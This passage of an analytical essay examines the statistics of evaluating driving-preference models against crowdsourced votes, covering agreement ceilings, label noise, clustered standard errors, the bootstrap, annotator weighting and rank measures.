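The Bradley–Terry labels are probably steadier than a simple vote count because they also draw on votes from other pairs. DriveCritic has only one annotator, so there is no vote margin from which to estimate any of these effects.

### What the 84.1% measures

In the 2021 test, the median annotator agreed with the aggregated labels 84.1% of the time. Each annotator's own votes helped determine the labels, which raises the figure. In the example where 60% of drivers prefer A, a voter agrees with the majority of all 14 votes about 63% of the time on average, counting a tie as half, but with the majority of the other 13 only about 55% of the time. On a nearly unanimous pair, including the voter's own vote makes almost no difference.

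A model that predicts the labels can also exceed 84.1%, because annotators report their own views while the model is scored on predicting the majority's. If 100 people vote on many pairs of drives and a different 16 dissent each time, the average person matches the majority 84% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular drive matches it 100% of the time.

The figure is closer to a ceiling for predicting single votes. Even a model that always knows the more popular drive will miss the votes of the minority, so the best it can do on a pair is the winning side's share of the vote. The published agreement bands give a rough average. Taking the middle of each band, the winning shares are 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%:

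(180 × 0.55 + 146 × 0.65 + 325 × 0.75 + 268 × 0.85 + 763 × 0.95) / 1,682 ≈ 0.83

The ceiling for single votes is therefore about 83%. It would be 78% if every pair lay at the bottom of its band and 88% if every pair lay at the top. The average winning share is also the share of votes that agree with the majority, so 83% and 84.1% measure nearly the same thing and should be close.

This ceiling can be compared with a model's accuracy on single votes, but not with its accuracy on labels. If 75% of the votes on a pair go to the winner, a model matches 75% of them by picking the winner and 25% by picking the loser. Based on the accuracies that Helou and colleagues give for each band, the random forest would match about 74% of single votes and the rulebook with its tree about 71%. Both are well below the 83% ceiling, so disagreement between people does not account for all of their errors.

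### How much error the votes can explain

Chang and colleagues attribute a significant part of their rulebook's roughly 20% error to variation in human judgement, citing the 84% figure as evidence. But that figure reflects how often individuals differ from the crowd, not how often the rulebook does. Variation in judgement could explain that part of the error only if enough labels were wrong by chance, because real differences of opinion don't make a label wrong.

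The number of labels that contradict what most drivers prefer can be estimated roughly. If every pair has 14 votes, the label follows the majority, and every level of support for drive A is equally likely before the vote, then a vote of 8 to 6 leaves a 30% chance that most drivers prefer the losing drive. The chance is 15% after 9 to 5 and 0.4% after 12 to 2, while a tie leaves it at 50% for either drive.

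The table combines these chances with the size of each band and the accuracies from 2021. The counts are estimated from rounded figures, so the last digits may not add up.

| Agreement | Pairs | Labels wrong by chance | Errors, rulebook with tree | Errors, random forest | Forest's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 180 | 66 | 77 | 70 | 6 |
| over 0.2, up to 0.4 | 146 | 22 | 49 | 51 | −1 |
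| over 0.4, up to 0.6 | 325 | 12 | 90 | 79 | 11 |
| over 0.6, up to 0.8 | 268 | 1 | 66 | 46 | 20 |
| over 0.8, up to 1 | 763 | 0 | 101 | 51 | 50 |
| All | 1,682 | 102 | 382 | 298 | 85 |

About 100 labels, or 6%, may be wrong by chance. A model that always picked the drive most people prefer would then score about 94%, far above any result so far. The estimate of wrong labels is probably too high, since the average pair has 24 votes.

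On the closest pairs, this perfect model would match only about 63% of the labels. The forest matches 60.9%, so a better model could gain very little there.

Chance explains far fewer of the errors on pairs with an agreement above 0.8, where almost no labels should be wrong by chance. These pairs account for about a quarter of the errors of the rulebook with its tree (101 of 382) and over half of the forest's advantage (50 of 85). The forest used the same violation scores, so the scores contain enough information to avoid many of the rulebook's errors.

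Chang and colleagues do not publish their rulebook's accuracy by agreement band, so the same breakdown is not possible. The rulebook makes about 320 errors in total, and chance could explain at most about 100 of them, or a third. That is a significant part, as they claim, but most of the errors must have other causes.

A weaker version of their argument is more convincing. People tend to split when two drives are about equally good, and on such pairs a small flaw in a rule or a weight is enough to change the model's choice. Disagreement then indicates that a pair is difficult but doesn't make its label wrong, so a better model could still get many of these pairs right, particularly in the bands between 0.2 and 0.6.

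### 1,682 pairs from 92 scenarios

Even with perfect labels, a model's accuracy would depend on which situations the researchers chose. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between the accuracy on a sample and the accuracy on all situations of the same kind. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.0 percentage point for an accuracy of 80% on 1,682 pairs.

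However, the pairs are not independent, because all the pairs from a scenario share a road layout and the same other road users, and many share a drive. If a rule scores one drive badly, the model may be wrong about several pairs that include that drive. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions often concern one passage of text. The ordinary formula holds if the answers within a group are uncorrelated, but if they are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation.

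For groups of equal size m, with a correlation ρ between the results on two pairs in the same group, the standard error becomes

√( p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] )

Scenarios have about 18.3 pairs on average. Helou and colleagues don't publish the correlation, but even an assumed value of 0.1 makes the expression in square brackets about 2.7. The standard error would then rise from 1.0 to 1.6 points, as if the dataset had only about 617 independent pairs. A 95% interval would extend about 3.2 points on either side of the accuracy. Unequal numbers of pairs per scenario raise the error further.

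Pohl and colleagues published results for each of their seven scenarios, so their study shows the effect with real votes. Their priority order matched 84.9% of 146 votes. The standard error is 3.0 points if the votes are treated as independent, but 5.7 points if it is calculated from the variation between scenarios. Adding participants would have given a more precise estimate of opinion on these seven scenarios, but testing whether the order works elsewhere requires more scenarios.

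### Testing two models on the same pairs

A paired test compares two models better than a separate standard error for each, because both models face the same pairs and much of the luck in the sample affects both. The test uses the difference between the models on each pair. Let d be 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The average of d is the gap in accuracy. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives its standard error for independent items as √(Var(d)/n), where Var(d) is the variance of d and n is the number of pairs. This error is smaller when the models are right and wrong together more often.

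Neither Helou and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues report a paired test or how often exactly one of two models was right about a pair. The table uses an assumed rate of 20% for such pairs. It gives each gap as a multiple of its standard error, first with all pairs treated as independent and then with a correlation of 0.1 between the differences within a scenario.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Multiple, independent pairs | Multiple, correlation of 0.1 |
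|---|---|---|---|
| Forest over 2021 rulebook with tree | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| New rulebook over 2021 rulebook with tree | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Forest over new rulebook | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Logistic regression over 2021 rulebook with tree | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Researchers usually treat a gap as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error. Only the forest's lead over the 2021 rulebook meets that standard in both columns. The new rulebook's improvement on the old one is uncertain, and we cannot tell from the data whether the forest or the new rulebook is better.

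An actual test would not need to assume a correlation. Researchers could resample whole scenarios, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Record which pairs each model gets right, using only predictions for scenarios outside the training data.
2. Draw 92 scenarios at random from the original 92, allowing repeats, and keep all the pairs from each scenario drawn.
3. Calculate the gap in accuracy between the two models on these pairs.
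4. Repeat the draw several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

If the range excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of scenarios alone. The software library *evalci* (2026) also resamples whole groups, for language-model tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because different wordings of one question are not independent. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language-model tests are 40 to 60% too small. Ignoring a correlation of 0.1 in the driving data would make the standard error about 39% too small.

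This procedure treats the trained models as fixed. To include the effect of training on different scenarios, researchers would have to retrain the forest on each draw and make sure that copies of the same scenario don't appear in both the training and the test data.

The bootstrap also keeps the same 65 annotators, so its range shows only how the result might vary if those people judged new scenarios. To include the variation from using other drivers, researchers would have to resample the annotators and recalculate the labels.

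### Why the spread between folds is not a confidence interval

The published accuracies have ± figures, such as 82.3 ± 2.4% for the forest. These appear to be the spread of results across the test folds, each of which contains about a fifth of the data. This spread shows how much accuracy varies between sets of about 18 scenarios, while a confidence interval should describe the uncertainty in the average over all 92. Overlapping ranges also don't show that two models tested on the same folds are equally accurate, since one could be two points better on every fold while both vary by three points from fold to fold.

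The standard error of an average is normally the spread divided by the square root of the number of results. With 50 results for each model, this gives the forest a standard error of 0.3 points, which is far too small because the 10 repetitions only divide the same 92 scenarios in different ways.

A smaller problem remains even with a single division into five folds. The errors on different folds are correlated, because any two training sets share most of their scenarios and each scenario is used for training in four rounds and for testing in the fifth. *Cross-validation* (2021), by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, shows that confidence intervals that ignore this correlation can miss the true value two to three times as often as they should.

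*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that, across 1,833 datasets, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 55% of the time. A standard correction for overlapping training data raised this to about 76%. Using the full spread between folds, without dividing by the square root of the number of folds, raised it to about 87%.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani propose a better method, a form of nested cross-validation that estimates the uncertainty of the result. It differs from the nested cross-validation of Helou and colleagues, which chooses the models' settings. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) gives another better method, a set of formulas that become accurate as the dataset grows, as long as small changes to the training data have little effect on the model. To use either method on the driving data, researchers would have to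 adapt it to groups of related pairs.

Shared training data hardly affects a rulebook, since nobody trains it, so the spread of its results gives some information about the scenarios. If pairs were independent, accuracy on a fold of about 336 pairs would vary by about 2 points. With a correlation of 0.1, it would vary by 3 to 4. The published figures are 2.8 for the 2021 rulebook with its tree and 1.8 for the new rulebook without tuning. These suggest that, at least for these two rulebooks, the true correlation is below 0.1 and the standard error of accuracy is between 1.0 and 1.6 points. The true values for the comparisons in the table above may therefore lie between those in its last two columns.

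### Leaving out a person's own votes

The simplest way to correct the 84.1% figure is to recalculate the labels without an annotator's votes before comparing that annotator with them. A model can then be compared with the same labels. This assumes that the remaining votes are enough for a stable label.

When 14 people vote on a pair, leaving out one person's vote can change the majority label only if the vote was tied. In a 7–7 tie, leaving out any one person puts the other side ahead by 7 to 6, so all 14 people count as disagreeing with the rest. If a third of the 180 closest pairs were ties, average agreement would fall by about 1.8 points, and the estimated ceiling for single votes would drop from 83% to about 81%.

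Chang and colleagues print a sample of the public data that lists only vote counts for each pair, such as 8 to 2. These counts are enough to calculate the average but not the median annotator's figure, which requires knowing who cast each vote.

### Scoring predicted vote shares

Accuracy treats a label from an 8–6 vote exactly like one from a 14–0 vote. Researchers could instead ask each model for the chance that a person will choose A, and score it against the votes. If a share p of drivers choose A and the model predicts q, its expected squared error on a random vote is

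(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part comes from disagreement between people and is the same for every model, so it cancels out when researchers compare two models. With p = 0.6, a model that predicts 0.6 has an expected error of 0.24, and one that predicts 0.95 has an expected error of about 0.36. Both models would have the same accuracy, because both pick A.

The method assumes that the voters on each pair are a fair sample of the people whose opinion matters. If a few annotators cast most of the votes on some pairs, the vote shares for those pairs mostly reflect those annotators' opinions. The method also needs probabilities, which a rulebook doesn't provide. An engineer could assign a probability to each rule that decides a pair, such as 95% for a collision rule and 70% for lane keeping, but would have to estimate these numbers from votes.

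### Giving careful annotators more weight

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model for working out patients' true answers from the records of several clinicians. It assumes that every item has a true label nobody can see, and that each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each answer for each true label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the model as one of the most influential in the field.

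When people choose between two drives shown in random order, each person's chance of giving the right answer should be enough to describe their reliability. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) mentions a model of this kind. The calculation starts with provisional labels, such as the majority votes. It estimates each person's accuracy from the labels, then uses those accuracies to improve the labels, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

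If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the vote of a person with accuracy h has a weight of ln(h/(1 − h)). The weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time. One vote from a 90% voter therefore outweighs five votes from 60% voters, but not six. A vote from someone who clicks at random has a weight of zero.

This works well against careless votes but relies on strong assumptions. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes each annotator's behaviour is constant and their errors are independent once the true label is known. Mistakes that many people share, such as missing a collision in an unclear video, make the model more confident in the wrong label. The model also assumes that a person is equally reliable on every pair, but people were almost unanimous on some pairs and evenly split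 on others. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the model simplifies reality, though it has proved very useful.

The assumption of a true label is the hardest to accept for driving. Suppose a third of the annotators consistently care more about clearance than staying in lane. The model would treat their choices as errors and give them less weight, so the labels would follow the majority's taste even more closely. If no way of driving is objectively best, the model would remove real differences of preference as if they were noise.

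### Rank measures

Another option is to replace accuracy with a measure of how well two rankings agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for checking whether a reward ranks drives or other behaviour as a person does. It is Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

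P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it adds no information about the forest, whose 82.3% accuracy becomes a TAC of 0.65. It is more useful for the 2021 rulebook without its tree, which leaves 118 pairs undecided. If these count as ties, P is about 1,234, Q is 330 and X is 118, which gives a TAC of 0.56. A model that ranked every pair would need an accuracy of about 78% to match this. TAC is therefore a standard way to score undecided pairs, although "incomparable" in a rulebook does not mean "equally good".

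TAC assumes that a person's preferences contain no cycles, which the Bradley–Terry labels guarantee, but it does little to correct for noisy votes. If researchers treated the 180 closest pairs as human ties, the forest's TAC would rise only from 0.65 to 0.66.

The case for noise resistance is stronger for a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient designed to train models. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to maximise the average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)). G₁ and G₂ are the model's total rewards for the two drives, y is 1 or −1 depending on which drive the person preferred, and α controls how steep the function is. Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, a pair that the model gets badly wrong barely changes the model's weights. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, such a pair keeps changing the weights, even if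 its label is wrong.

A test in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* used 1,429 pairs of drives and counted the one with the shorter lap time as preferred. Ordinary training gave the reward for progress a weight of 0.5, and the new method gave it 7.0. Cars trained with the rewards from ordinary training averaged 277.7 seconds per lap, and those trained with the rewards from the new method averaged 270.7.

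They also prove that, as α grows very large, noisy labels lead to the same best reward as clean ones. The proof requires that each label is less than 50% likely to be wrong and that at least one reward the model can represent ranks every pair correctly. A weighted sum of 14 violation scores probably fails the second condition. If logistic regression, at 79.1%, is close to the best such sum, no choice of weights will match every clean label, and the guarantee does not apply.

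### A learned model as the yardstick

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose judging a simple model against a large learned model instead of against people's votes. They used the Moral Machine data, which has about 40 million votes on whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They worked with the 15.2 million votes on cases where the car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

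Let f be the true share of people who choose an option, g the simple model's prediction, and y the share in the data. The average squared difference between y and g equals the true error, (f − g)², plus the noise in the data. If a large model's prediction f̂ replaces y, the noise disappears, but the large model's own errors take its place. The average squared difference is now

(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²

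The large model is the better standard for comparison if the last two terms are, on average, smaller than the noise. Nobody can check this directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assume it holds once the large model predicts people's choices better than the simple model.

When Agrawal and colleagues first compared their simple model with the data, its largest error was on a question in which 99.4% of 649 people chose to hit four humans and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar questions, only 11 to 26% chose to hit the humans. They attributed this result to noise. With 649 respondents, sampling chance could hardly produce it, so a fault in the data seems more likely. The neural network they used as a benchmark predicted that 17% would choose to hit the humans, which is within the range for the similar questions.

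The largest differences between the simple model and the network were more informative. They showed that people tend to save humans over animals even when the humans are crossing illegally. By adding this principle and others, Agrawal and colleagues raised the simple model's accuracy on single answers from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. They then confirmed three of the subtler patterns in new experiments with about 2,000 people.

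Always picking the more popular answer to each question would have been right 80.4% of the time. Like the 83% estimate for the driving votes, this ceiling is somewhat too high because the same answers are used both to identify the more popular option and to test the prediction.

The approach would be risky with the Reasonable Crowd data. The network learned from millions of answers and received a full description of each question, while the forest had only 92 scenarios and 14 scores. The forest beats the 2021 rulebook, which passes the test that Agrawal and colleagues use, but it is less reliable than the votes on many pairs. It contradicts about 51 of the near-unanimous labels, which are almost certainly right. If the forest were the standard, the rulebook's ranking of the pair with a vehicle collision and a pedestrian collision would have counted as an error, although most people agreed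 with that ranking.

The forest also cannot reveal a rule that is missing from its inputs, such as giving way at a crosswalk. On a pair that depends on such a rule, the forest and the rulebook could give the same wrong answer. A model trained on the videos or on the recorded movements of all road users might detect the missing rule, but it would need far more than 92 scenarios to be a reliable benchmark.
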